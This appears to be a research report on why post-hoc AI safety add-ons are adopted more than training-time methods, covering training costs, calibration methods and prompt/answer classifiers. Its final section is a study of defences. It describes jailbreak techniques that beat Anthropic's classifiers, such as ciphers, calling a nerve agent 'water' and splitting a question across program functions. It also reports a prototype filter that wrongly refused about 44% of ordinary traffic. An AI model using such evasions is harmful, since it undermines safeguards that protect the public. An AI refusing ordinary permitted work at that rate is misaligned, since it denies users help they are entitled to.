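# Why safety techniques that require retraining are adopted less than post-hoc add-ons

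## Where safety can be added to a model, and what adoption means

AI safety methods are techniques that make an AI model less likely to cause harm, whether through misuse or through its own bad behavior. A post-hoc method, or add-on, works on a finished model without changing its weights, the billions of numbers the model learned in training. A filter that blocks requests for help with a chemical weapon is an add-on, even if the filter is itself a small trained model. A training-time method changes the data, objective (the quantity that training tries to improve), training algorithm or architecture used to make the main model. Removing texts on dangerous viruses from the data before training begins is a training-time method.

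A common claim is that add-ons spread through the industry while training-time methods mostly stay in research papers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trend, a growing reliance on external mechanisms that monitor, steer and constrain a model without the expense of retraining it. This seems odd at first, because the safety standards the paper takes from other industries rank inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and instructions to the user last.

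The claim that safety techniques requiring retraining are adopted less than post-hoc add-ons is a hypothesis. It could fail if training-time methods are widely used without outsiders knowing, or if "retraining" is too loose a word to explain anything. Adoption here means documented use in a model or product that people rely on, so a published paper or an internal experiment does not count.

### The stages of a model's life

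Developers build large language models in stages, and most publish little about each stage. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published much more with *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). It released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models and recorded how long each step took. The 32-billion-weight model in that family is small beside the leading commercial models, but it is one of the few for which an outsider can work out the cost of redoing a stage.

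Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. The model is trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Training the Olmo model on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips, followed by 35 days on 1,024. A safety method at this stage can exclude certain documents from the training data, alter the training objective, or change the design of the network.

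Midtraining continues training the model on a much smaller set of selected documents. Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and general knowledge, and mixed in instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later training. This took about a day and a half, and training on very long documents took another day. During midtraining, a safety team could add texts that describe the conduct it wants.

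Post-training turns the pretrained model, which only continues text, into an assistant. For Olmo 3 it took about nine days and had three steps: fine-tuning on example answers, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests during post-training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reports in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that developers typically combine examples of refusal with reinforcement learning from human ratings, or from the ratings of an AI system that applies written principles.

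At deployment, developers can add safety measures without changing the model's weights. They can add a classifier, a separate model that checks prompts or answers for harmful content. A probe does a similar job with less compute. It is a very small classifier that runs on the main model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing an input. Activation steering adds a chosen direction to those numbers to change the model's behaviour. Developers can also put standing instructions in the prompt and limit who gets access.

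The stages depend on one another, so changing an early one invalidates the work done in later ones. Ettinger and colleagues note that there is so little theory of post-training, especially reinforcement learning, that they have to find good settings for each base model by experiment.

| Where the change enters | What has to run again | Time this took for Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data, objective or architecture | Every stage | About 56 days |
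| Midtraining documents | Midtraining, long-document training and post-training | About 11.5 days |
| Post-training examples or rewards | Some or all of post-training | Up to 9 days |
| Deployment | Nothing in the main model | None |

At $2 per chip-hour, the 56 days come to $2.75 million, of which the main pretraining run accounts for about $1.95 million and midtraining for roughly $74,000. Pretraining took an even larger share for *EngGPT2* (2026), a model that cost about €500,000 to train. It used about 235,000 of the 250,000 chip-hours, while post-training used about 4,000. Pretraining also uses most of the text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining the smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion weights, compared with 150 billion for midtraining and 45 billion for post-training.

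Post-training is cheap only by comparison, though, and less so than it was. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever-larger pretraining runs to heavy reinforcement learning on existing models. The Chinese company Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning alone for the larger model in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), nearly as much as the whole Olmo run cost, though for a far bigger model already trained on 30 trillion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues later ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce an improved version of Olmo. Experiments on small models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggest that the shift will go further. The best share of computing to give to reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to about 28% as models grew from 50 million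 to 680 million weights. It is unclear whether that holds at commercial scale, but a safety method that requires repeating all of post-training is probably getting more expensive.

### How much retraining a method needs

Labs train new models regularly, so they rarely have to retrain a finished model from scratch to make a safety change. If the change is ready before a planned run, they can include it in that run. They then have to filter the text or test the change, and the model may lose some quality. They have to wait for the next run or pay for an extra one only if the change isn't ready in time.

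Developers may have to wait a long time to use a safety technique that changes pretraining, because it requires a new base model. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all its gains came from post-training. This is the firm's claim, not a disclosure by OpenAI. If it is right, even a very good new method of filtering pretraining data could not have been used in OpenAI's flagship models during that time.

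At the other extreme, some training-time methods require almost no extra work. If a lab already has one AI system grade another's answers against written principles, it may be able to change safety behaviour by rewriting a sentence in the grader's prompt before a fine-tuning run it had already planned. A new architecture and a reworded prompt both "require retraining", but labs are unlikely to treat them alike.

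Add-ons can also require training. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new version of the main model, although this is often quick.

The cost of a final training run is also a poor guide to the cost of developing a new training method. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies, but they suggest that the table above leaves out the substantial cost of experiments. A new pretraining method needs a share of the experimental budget, and probably has to work at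 several smaller scales before anyone will risk a large run on it. By contrast, a team can test an add-on directly on the model it is meant to protect.

### Who is in a position to adopt

A lab that trains its own models can act at every stage. For everyone else the options narrow quickly.

Some developers start from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. They can fine-tune it, read its activations, and filter its inputs and outputs. But they usually cannot go back to an earlier stage of training. Ettinger and colleagues observe that open-weight releases normally include the final checkpoint but not the data used to train it. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, one of the strongest open models of its size when Olmo 3 appeared, was released without even its base model, the version before post-training. A developer who wants a Qwen model that was never trained on text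 about dangerous viruses would have to pretrain a new one.

A customer who reaches a model only through a company's interface has even fewer options. They can reword the prompt, check inputs and outputs, and decide who may use the product. They cannot access the activations, so they can't use probes or steering, even though both are add-ons. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they keep the weights and decide which changes to allow.

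Customers use add-ons because they have no other option, so a survey of organisations that use AI would show add-ons far ahead of retraining for reasons that have little to do with the merits of either approach. Labs' choices are more informative because labs could do both.

Labs that release their weights have an incentive to build safety into the model instead of adding it afterward. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filter. Safety measures must be in the weights to survive the download, and even then they may not last. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples undid a model's refusal training.

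### Leike's three taxes

An alignment tax is any additional burden of aligning an AI system. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from around the time of ChatGPT's launch. A performance tax means that the model does worse at something than its unaligned counterpart. A development tax covers researchers' time, computing and pay for human raters. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one fit to release. Kokotajlo (2020) had made a similar distinction between performance, cost and date in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, and argued that which matters most depends on the kind of race a developer is in.

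Leike's most useful step is to measure lost performance by the extra computing needed to recover it. Suppose the unaligned model scores Z on some task and the aligned one scores Z′, which is lower. The aligned model can often make up the difference at inference (while it is answering) by producing several answers and keeping the best. If getting back to Z takes T% more computing, the tax is T%. A model that always needs the best of two answers uses twice as much computing, so its tax is 100%.

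Leike's second example is a model that needs the best of four answers, but only on 10% of tasks. He calculates the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%, which is slightly too high. The model would have produced one of those four answers anyway, so by the rule he used for best-of-two, the extra is 3 × 10%, or 30%. The 40% figure is exact if the model gives an ordinary answer, discards it, and then produces four new ones. Either way, a fault that shows up on one task in ten can add 30% or more to running costs. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch providers so easily.

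The measure works only if something can pick out the best answer, which takes resources of its own, and if more attempts would help. If a filter wrongly blocks a chemistry student's question, or the model never learned the relevant chemistry, more sampling won't produce the answer.

Leike guessed that the development tax for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early fine-tuned assistant, was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. He expected most of that effort to stay the same regardless of model size, so its share of the total would shrink as models grew. The delay fell from nine months for GPT-3 to about three months by the time he wrote, because his team could reuse code and data. These figures are now out of date, but it probably still takes a lab much more work to build a training pipeline the first time than to make each later change that fits into it. The tax can also be negative, when alignment training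 makes a model more useful to its customers.

Add-ons and training-time methods tend to require different resources at different times. A classifier adds computing to every exchange for as long as the product runs. A pretraining filter adds little or no computing per answer, but it takes development effort before the run and may cause delay. For a model with enough users, the filter could well be cheaper in total. The timing still favours the add-on, because a company deciding whether to release next month faces the delay first.

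### Evidence of adoption, and its gaps

Outsiders cannot directly observe which safety methods a lab uses, so the evidence comes mostly from documents. The document closest to the product is the system card, in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. Such documents are sometimes missing or late. Stanford University (2025) noted that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was significantly late with its model card for Gemini 2.5.

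*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Some of the fall may come from a rewritten set of questions and from newcomers such as DeepSeek and xAI, but returning companies' scores also fell, OpenAI's by 14 points and Meta's by 29. Training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Disclosure about data was also weak in the two earlier editions, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

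That gap affects the two kinds of method differently. When a classifier blocks a request, the user has some evidence that the classifier exists. Users get no such evidence of a filter on pretraining data, and the developer may have commercial or legal reasons to keep quiet about the data as a whole. Documented adoption would therefore favour add-ons even if both kinds were used equally. But a company that had filtered its data for safety would normally want the credit, so silence is weak evidence that a company hasn't done so.

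Outside indexes also depend on what companies disclose. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), independent experts graded nine companies using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and often cannot distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice.

Industry reports come from people with inside knowledge, but they don't make clear which developer does what. The Frontier Model Forum covers both measures its members use and ones they are only researching, mostly without naming the members. It says that developers "rely more heavily on post-deployment mitigations", which is perhaps the nearest thing to direct support for the claim. But it is comparing deployment safeguards with attempts to limit what a model knows, such as specialised smaller models and the removal of knowledge after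 training, and not with refusal training, which it treats as normal practice. The Forum's reason is that developers can implement and assess deployment safeguards more reliably, whereas Ziosi and colleagues mention the more usual reason, the computing cost of retraining. Cheaper training should lead developers to adopt techniques that require retraining if cost is the obstacle, but not if reliability is.

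Company safety policies are more specific. METR compared twelve of them as of December 2025, and all contain some kind of deployment safeguard. Several cover refusal. Magic promises to train its models to refuse harmful requests, Google DeepMind lists safety post-training, and Microsoft and Amazon have equivalents. The policies of Magic, Cohere and Amazon include classifiers or filters on prompts and answers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft describe monitoring and some form of vetting for trusted users. xAI combines training for honesty with a simple add-on, an instruction in the system prompt not to deceive.

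Among the passages on deployment safeguards that METR quotes, only Amazon's mentions training data. It describes a review "across various model training stages" to find and redact material that could lead to unsafe behaviour. The policies mostly describe post-training measures and add-ons, with very little about pretraining. But the lack of any mention of training data in the other eleven companies' passages is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR gathered them under a heading about preventing misuse of a model's dangerous capabilities, where a data filter does not obviously belong. Several policies also commit to few specific measures or none. Magic writes only that it "may implement" output classifiers, OpenAI's passages describe a procedure for choosing safeguards, and Meta's make the choice depend on test results and the release strategy.

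## Confidence calibration: temperature scaling against Bayesian networks and ensembles

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. This matters for safety because people and other software use a model's confidence to decide when to step in. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hospital that hands a case to a doctor when its diagnostic network is unsure. If the network is 95% confident in a wrong diagnosis, the doctor may never see the case.

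Calibration is a good first test of the claim about adoption because an add-on competes with several methods that need more or different training, and researchers have compared them on the same tasks.

### Measuring overconfidence

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. They then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

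ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. On 60 of them its confidence averages 90%, but 45 are right, which is 75%. On the other 40 its confidence averages 60%, and 24 are right, which is 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 percentage points.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. If 30% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 30% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a doctor tell which patients have it. The choice of bins also biases ECE (Wang, 2023, *Calibration in Deep Learning*), so small differences in ECE don't mean much.

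Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. One 110-layer network, which sorted small pictures into 100 categories, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%. Ordinary training seems to be the cause, because it rewards a network for putting a high probability on the correct label. Once the network labels almost every training picture correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. In one run, the error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% during this phase, while the probabilities got worse. A developer who stopped training early to avoid the overconfidence would have had a less accurate network.

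### Correcting confidence with one number

Temperature scaling leaves the training alone and corrects the confidence afterwards. A classifier gives each possible answer i a score z_i, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same positive number T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If three answers have scores of 4, 2 and 0, T = 1 leaves the scores unchanged, and the top answer's probability is 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4 + 1), or 0.87. At T = 2 the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the top answer's probability falls to 7.4 / (7.4 + 2.7 + 1), or 0.67. A T below 1 would make the model more confident.

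The developer chooses T using held-out data, which are labelled examples not used in training. The training examples would not work, because the network gets nearly all of them right and its high confidence looks justified. For each candidate T, the developer takes the probability the rescaled model gives to each correct answer, adds up the negative logarithms, and keeps the T with the smallest total. Confident mistakes add much more to this total. A correct answer given a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, while one given 0.9 adds only 0.1. Guo and colleagues could find the best T in about ten steps, which took a fraction of a second.

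Dividing all the scores by the same positive number can't change their order. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, and in Leike's terms the performance tax is zero.

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 19 combinations of model and dataset, covering images and text, and it lowered the ECE in 18 of them. The exception, a set of Reuters news articles, already had an ECE below 1%. For the 110-layer network, the ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, for example, fits a table of numbers instead of a single T. With 100 categories, the table has 10,000 entries, far too many to fit on a small held-out set, and the network's ECE rose from 16.5% to 25.5%.

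### What Bayesian networks and ensembles offer instead

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every input. It can correct a network that is overconfident on average, but it can't detect when a scan comes from a machine that wasn't in the training data. When there are only two possible answers, it also can't change which of two inputs the network is more confident about.

A Bayesian neural network is meant to deal with this. Instead of one value for each weight, it keeps a probability distribution over all the weights that would fit the training data reasonably well. It then averages the predictions of these possible networks:

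p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the input, y the answer, D the training data and w the weights. The possible networks should mostly agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on strange ones, and disagreement makes the average less confident. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. In a common approach, variational inference, the network learns a mean and a spread for each weight. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that this doubles the number of learned parameters and adds considerable overhead to both training and prediction.

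*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative that is much easier to understand. The developer trains the same network several times from different random starting points and averages the predictions. An ensemble commonly has five networks, so it requires five training runs, storage for five sets of weights, and five forward passes (runs of the input through a network) for each prediction. Training five copies of Olmo 3 would cost nearly $14 million, based on the earlier estimate of $2.75 million for one run. Each answer would also take 400% more computing, whereas Leike thought an extra 10% might be prohibitive.

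An ensemble is hard to classify as either an add-on or a training-time method. The developer can leave the training recipe unchanged, but has to run it five times to build a five-model ensemble.

Methods that imitate ensembles with less compute tend to lose the disagreement between members that makes ensembles work. BatchEnsemble, for example, gives each member a small variation on one shared set of weights. Gillis and Trappenberg cite evidence that these members behave almost identically and are poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. A more promising method is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, which changes the architecture so that unusual inputs stay far from familiar ones inside the network. According to their survey, it matches an ensemble's calibration while using little more compute than a single model to run. However, a developer has to build it in from the start.

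### Head-to-head results

In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) trained networks on a standard set of small photographs and then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of images. The last column of the table below gives the percentage chance that a network was less confident about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one, so 50 is no better than a coin toss. The table also includes the Laplace approximation, a Bayesian add-on described in the next part.

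| Method | Average confidence on unfamiliar images | Success at telling them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.1% | 92.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 65.4% | 94.0 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 58.8% | 88.7 |
| Laplace approximation, default settings | 69.0% | 92.2 |
| Laplace approximation, most robust settings | 55.7% | 92.4 |

Every method made the network less confident about unfamiliar images. But the variational network was worse than the ordinary one at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, presumably because it had also lost confidence on the familiar ones. The Laplace approximation was only slightly better than the ordinary network, while the ensemble made about a quarter fewer ranking mistakes. The ensemble and the variational network needed two to five times as much compute as a single network, and the Laplace approximation needed almost no extra.

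Daxberger and colleagues left temperature scaling out of that comparison but included it in another, which tested more realistic changes in the data, such as tumour images from new hospitals and satellite photographs from different years. There the Laplace approximation was much better calibrated than the uncorrected models and about as well calibrated as ensembles and temperature scaling. So temperature scaling, which fits only one number, still worked fairly well on data that differed from the data used to fit it.

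Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran a large comparison of methods on data that had shifted away from the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude from it that ensembles beat the approximate Bayesian methods, and that a model calibrated on familiar data can still be confidently wrong after a shift. They treat ensembles as the gold standard, but note that the advantage shrinks when researchers calibrate the individual networks properly.

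*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) found a more extreme failure in five models that predict kidney disease. Their ECE was between 0 and 2.2% on patients from the original dataset, with post-hoc correction applied where it helped, but between 68% and 76% on 97 patients from an American hospital. The test was deliberately harsh, since seven of the 24 measurements were missing for every American patient and the disease was far less common among them. The models could no longer rank these patients better than chance. Rescaling their confidence could not have fixed them, and an ensemble might well have failed too.

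Ensembles can also make calibration worse. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery showed that averaging several networks generally lowers confidence, which helps only if the networks were already overconfident. Mixup, a popular training technique that blends pairs of images and their labels, often leaves networks underconfident. When Rahaman and Thiery averaged versions of a Mixup-trained network, each made by randomly switching off parts of it, the ECE on the 100-category pictures rose from 4.9% to 9.1%.

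To fix this, they averaged the networks' predictions first and then fit a single temperature to the result. When training data were scarce, this could halve the ECE of an ordinary ensemble. A developer who has the resources to train an ensemble therefore still has a use for temperature scaling, so it would be a mistake to count adopters of one method as non-adopters of the other.

### The Laplace approximation

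The Laplace approximation turns a finished network into an approximate Bayesian one. It starts from the trained weights and measures how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move away from them. If the loss rises steeply in some direction, the data pin the weights down well in that direction. If it is nearly flat, many other values would have fitted about as well. The method represents this as a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights:

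p(w | D) ≈ N(w*, H⁻¹)

Here w* stands for the trained weights, N for a normal distribution, and H for the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. H is hard to use because it has a row and a column for every weight, which would mean 49 billion billion entries for a network with 7 billion weights. Practical versions simplify the matrix and often treat only the last layer as uncertain. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the last-layer version ignores any uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers extract.

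Several papers attribute the method's appeal to the fact that it works on existing models. *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) calls it feasible for language models because it requires no changes to training, which users of a pretrained model cannot make, and no extra models, which would cost too much. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) says it has recently become more popular among Bayesian deep learning researchers.

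The history only partly fits this explanation. David MacKay applied the method to neural networks in 1992, so it had been available as an add-on for almost thirty years when Daxberger and colleagues wrote that it was "far less widespread than other methods". The more popular alternatives included deep ensembles and variational networks, which require more or different training. If avoiding retraining were enough to make a method spread, this one should have been more widely used than either of them.

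Daxberger and colleagues blamed misconceptions, such as the belief that the method was hard to implement or must perform poorly. The belief about difficulty was partly true, since by their own account an efficient version took hundreds of lines of code. They released a software package that reduced this to a few lines and, by default, leaves the trained network unchanged and applies the method to its last layer. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) credits the package with "a flurry of research". Ready-made software seems to have mattered at least as much as avoiding retraining, though this evidence comes from research papers rather than deployed products.

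Even this add-on requires more than the model's weights, because the package computes the curvature from the training data. Open-weight releases usually leave that data out, so someone who downloads such a model would have to substitute other data or apply the method only to a part they had fine-tuned themselves.

### Who uses these methods

There seems to be no public count of how many deployed models use temperature scaling, ensembles or Bayesian methods. The evidence is indirect and mostly concerns research.

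Some evidence favours the add-on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a practical guide to fast decision-making models, still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective post-hoc method and supplies code for it. The Python library scikit-learn provides wrappers that apply two older post-hoc methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, to a trained classifier. Eniolade used both methods. Daxberger and colleagues wrote that Bayesian networks had "not gained much traction in practice", and reported common complaints that they are hard to implement and tune, and take a lot of computation to train.

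However, the guide compares temperature scaling only with other post-hoc methods. Wang does too, and says that Platt scaling and its relatives are more popular than the alternatives because they are simple and efficient. Neither comparison shows whether developers prefer add-ons to retraining. Rahaman and Thiery count both ensembling and temperature scaling among the most widely used methods where data are scarce. Training a small network five times takes little compute, so the compute requirement that rules out an ensemble of large language models hardly matters there.

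Medicine is the field where researchers have tried to count how many machine learning studies address uncertainty. *Modeling unknowns* (Campagner, Biganzoli and colleagues, 2025), an editorial introducing a special journal issue, reports that fewer than 4% of studies of machine learning in healthcare do so explicitly. Eniolade and others have since repeated the figure, but its origin is unclear. *Show and tell* (Marconi and Cabitza, 2025) searched nine leading medical informatics journals for the years 2010 to 2023 and found 6,459 articles on machine learning. Of these, 3.7% mentioned testing a model on outside data, and only 17 articles, or 0.3%, mentioned uncertainty quantification or a similar phrase. Cabitza is an author of both publications, so the editorial's "fewer than 4%" may be the 3.7% for outside testing, mistakenly reported as the figure for uncertainty.

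The 0.3% is probably too low. Marconi and Cabitza searched titles, abstracts and keywords for a few exact phrases, so they would have missed a paper that only mentioned "calibration". They acknowledge missing relevant work on conformal prediction, an add-on that gives a set of possible answers instead of one. Many of the papers they found used Bayesian methods, which goes against the claim that add-ons dominate, but the search may have favored those papers because "uncertainty quantification" is the phrase Bayesian researchers would tend to use.

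Even if the true share is ten times higher, most of these studies use neither kind of method. Temperature scaling takes a fraction of a second to fit and cannot reduce accuracy, so neither compute nor lost accuracy can be the main reason most medical studies leave uncertainty out. More likely, journals and customers ask for accuracy, and few of them ask whether the probabilities are right.

There is very little evidence from deployed systems. Eniolade cites a study by Liou and colleagues of a model that predicts malnutrition in a large American healthcare system. They found that its calibration had drifted and it needed recalibrating after deployment. This shows why an add-on would suit a hospital, since staff can correct the probabilities using data from recent patients without rebuilding the model, but one example is little evidence of how often hospitals do so.

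### Calibration in chat models

A pretrained language model is also a classifier. It scores every possible next token, and its training rewards accurate probabilities, but post-training can make them less accurate. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) shows that the model's ECE on multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.7% before post-training to 7.4% afterward. Post-training rewards answers that human raters like or that turn out to be correct, and neither reward encourages the model to keep its probabilities accurate.

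A lab could fix this for multiple-choice questions with temperature scaling. Ordinary conversation is harder, because a token's probability depends on the choice of wording as well as the truth of the answer. For example, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" make the same claim but split the probability between them. The "temperature" setting in many chat interfaces uses the same formula, but it controls how varied the answers are and gives no estimate of whether they are true.

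A customer who reaches the model only through a company's interface may not receive the scores, and so may have nothing to rescale. They can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, compare those percentages with the model's accuracy on a few hundred questions whose answers they know, and correct them accordingly. This is still an add-on, but it works only if the stated percentages carry some information.

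Training can target calibration directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) had a model state a confidence q with each answer during reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that number. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, its average reward is highest when it states 70%. A developer who already runs reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers could add this with a small change to the reward.

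Another approach is to penalize wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. It proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t and subtracting t / (1 − t) points for each error. With t at 75%, an error loses three points. A model that is 60% sure would then score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so it should abstain. This requires new scoring rules more than new algorithms, and the developers and buyers who rank models by the old tests would have to accept the new rules.

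## Filters on prompts and answers: classifiers and probes at Anthropic and Google

Temperature scaling takes almost no effort or compute, yet there is little public evidence of it in deployed products. Filters that check a chat model's prompts and answers take far more work to build and compute to run, but the leading developers use them anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) calls such monitors standard for frontier models and cites system cards from Anthropic and Google. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI also uses a light filter to pick out conversations on dangerous topics and pass them to a classifier that requires more compute.

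### How a filter runs beside an unchanged model

The filter scores how likely each prompt and answer is to be harmful. If a score passes a threshold, the surrounding software blocks the prompt or cuts the answer off. The main model still refuses many harmful requests by itself because of its post-training.

The threshold matters a great deal because almost all users are harmless. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag about 100 harmless conversations for every attack it catches.

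Chat products show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the filter can't wait for the end. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained theirs to predict after every token whether the complete answer would be harmful:

loss = λ · L_next + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, p_t is the classifier's estimate after t tokens, and BCE is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. L_next is the ordinary penalty for mispredicting the next token. The team kept it, weighted by λ, so that the classifier would not fit its examples too closely.

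### Anthropic's prototype

Anthropic designed these classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to almost every question in a dangerous field, as if the model had no safeguards. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice trying to make a chemical weapon would need one, because the work takes many steps and they can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

The training data are synthetic and start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model without refusal training writes prompts for every category on the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. The team creates variants of these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting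 them in the style of known jailbreaks, and has another model invent new attacks. It also adds a large pool of ordinary harmless text. To cover a new danger, the team can edit the list and generate the data again.

The prototype had one classifier for prompts and one for answers. Both were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part. They had to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of their 113 reports met this standard for all ten questions. Anthropic reports "over 3,000 hours" of this red teaming (attacking a system to test it), which is the cautious end of an estimate with a mean of 4,720 hours.

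The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The low running costs often quoted alongside the thousands of hours of human attacks therefore come from a different system than the one those attacks tested.

Sharma and colleagues also made a rare direct comparison between training and an add-on, using a sample of the participants' prompts. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and refusal training lowered this only to 14%. Adding the prompt classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The comparison is unfair to refusal training because participants had written these prompts to get past classifiers, often by disguising a question so heavily that it probably lost much of its harmful meaning. That would explain why even the model with no safety training gave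 so few harmful answers.

### The cheaper version of 2025

The better-known figures come from a second system. Sharma and colleagues built its classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanded the list of harmless topics and reset the thresholds. The new classifiers guarded a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered only chemical weapons.

Running the classifiers took 23.7% more computing than running the same Sonnet model alone, more than twice the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the share refused was 0.38 percentage points higher than with the unguarded model. Anthropic notes that this increase, about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant. The narrow topic probably helped keep refusals low, since the improved method wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic when Sharma and colleagues applied it to the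 prototype's broader rules.

In return, the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts fell from 86% to 4.4%. Human attackers did better. In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded for five days. By the end, four of the 339 participants had gotten answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful tricks included using ciphers and replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water".

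### Judging the whole exchange

Those tricks worked because the classifiers checked prompts and answers separately. A prompt classifier can miss an instruction to call a nerve agent "water", and a classifier that checks only the answer can't distinguish the result from harmless advice about water. Other attackers split a question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble the question.

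Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt. The new classifier used 50% more compute than the previous generation because a Haiku-sized model now had to read every answer as well as every prompt.

They recovered the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. If the cheap classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the better one costs c₂, and a fraction f of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

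C = c₁ + f · c₂

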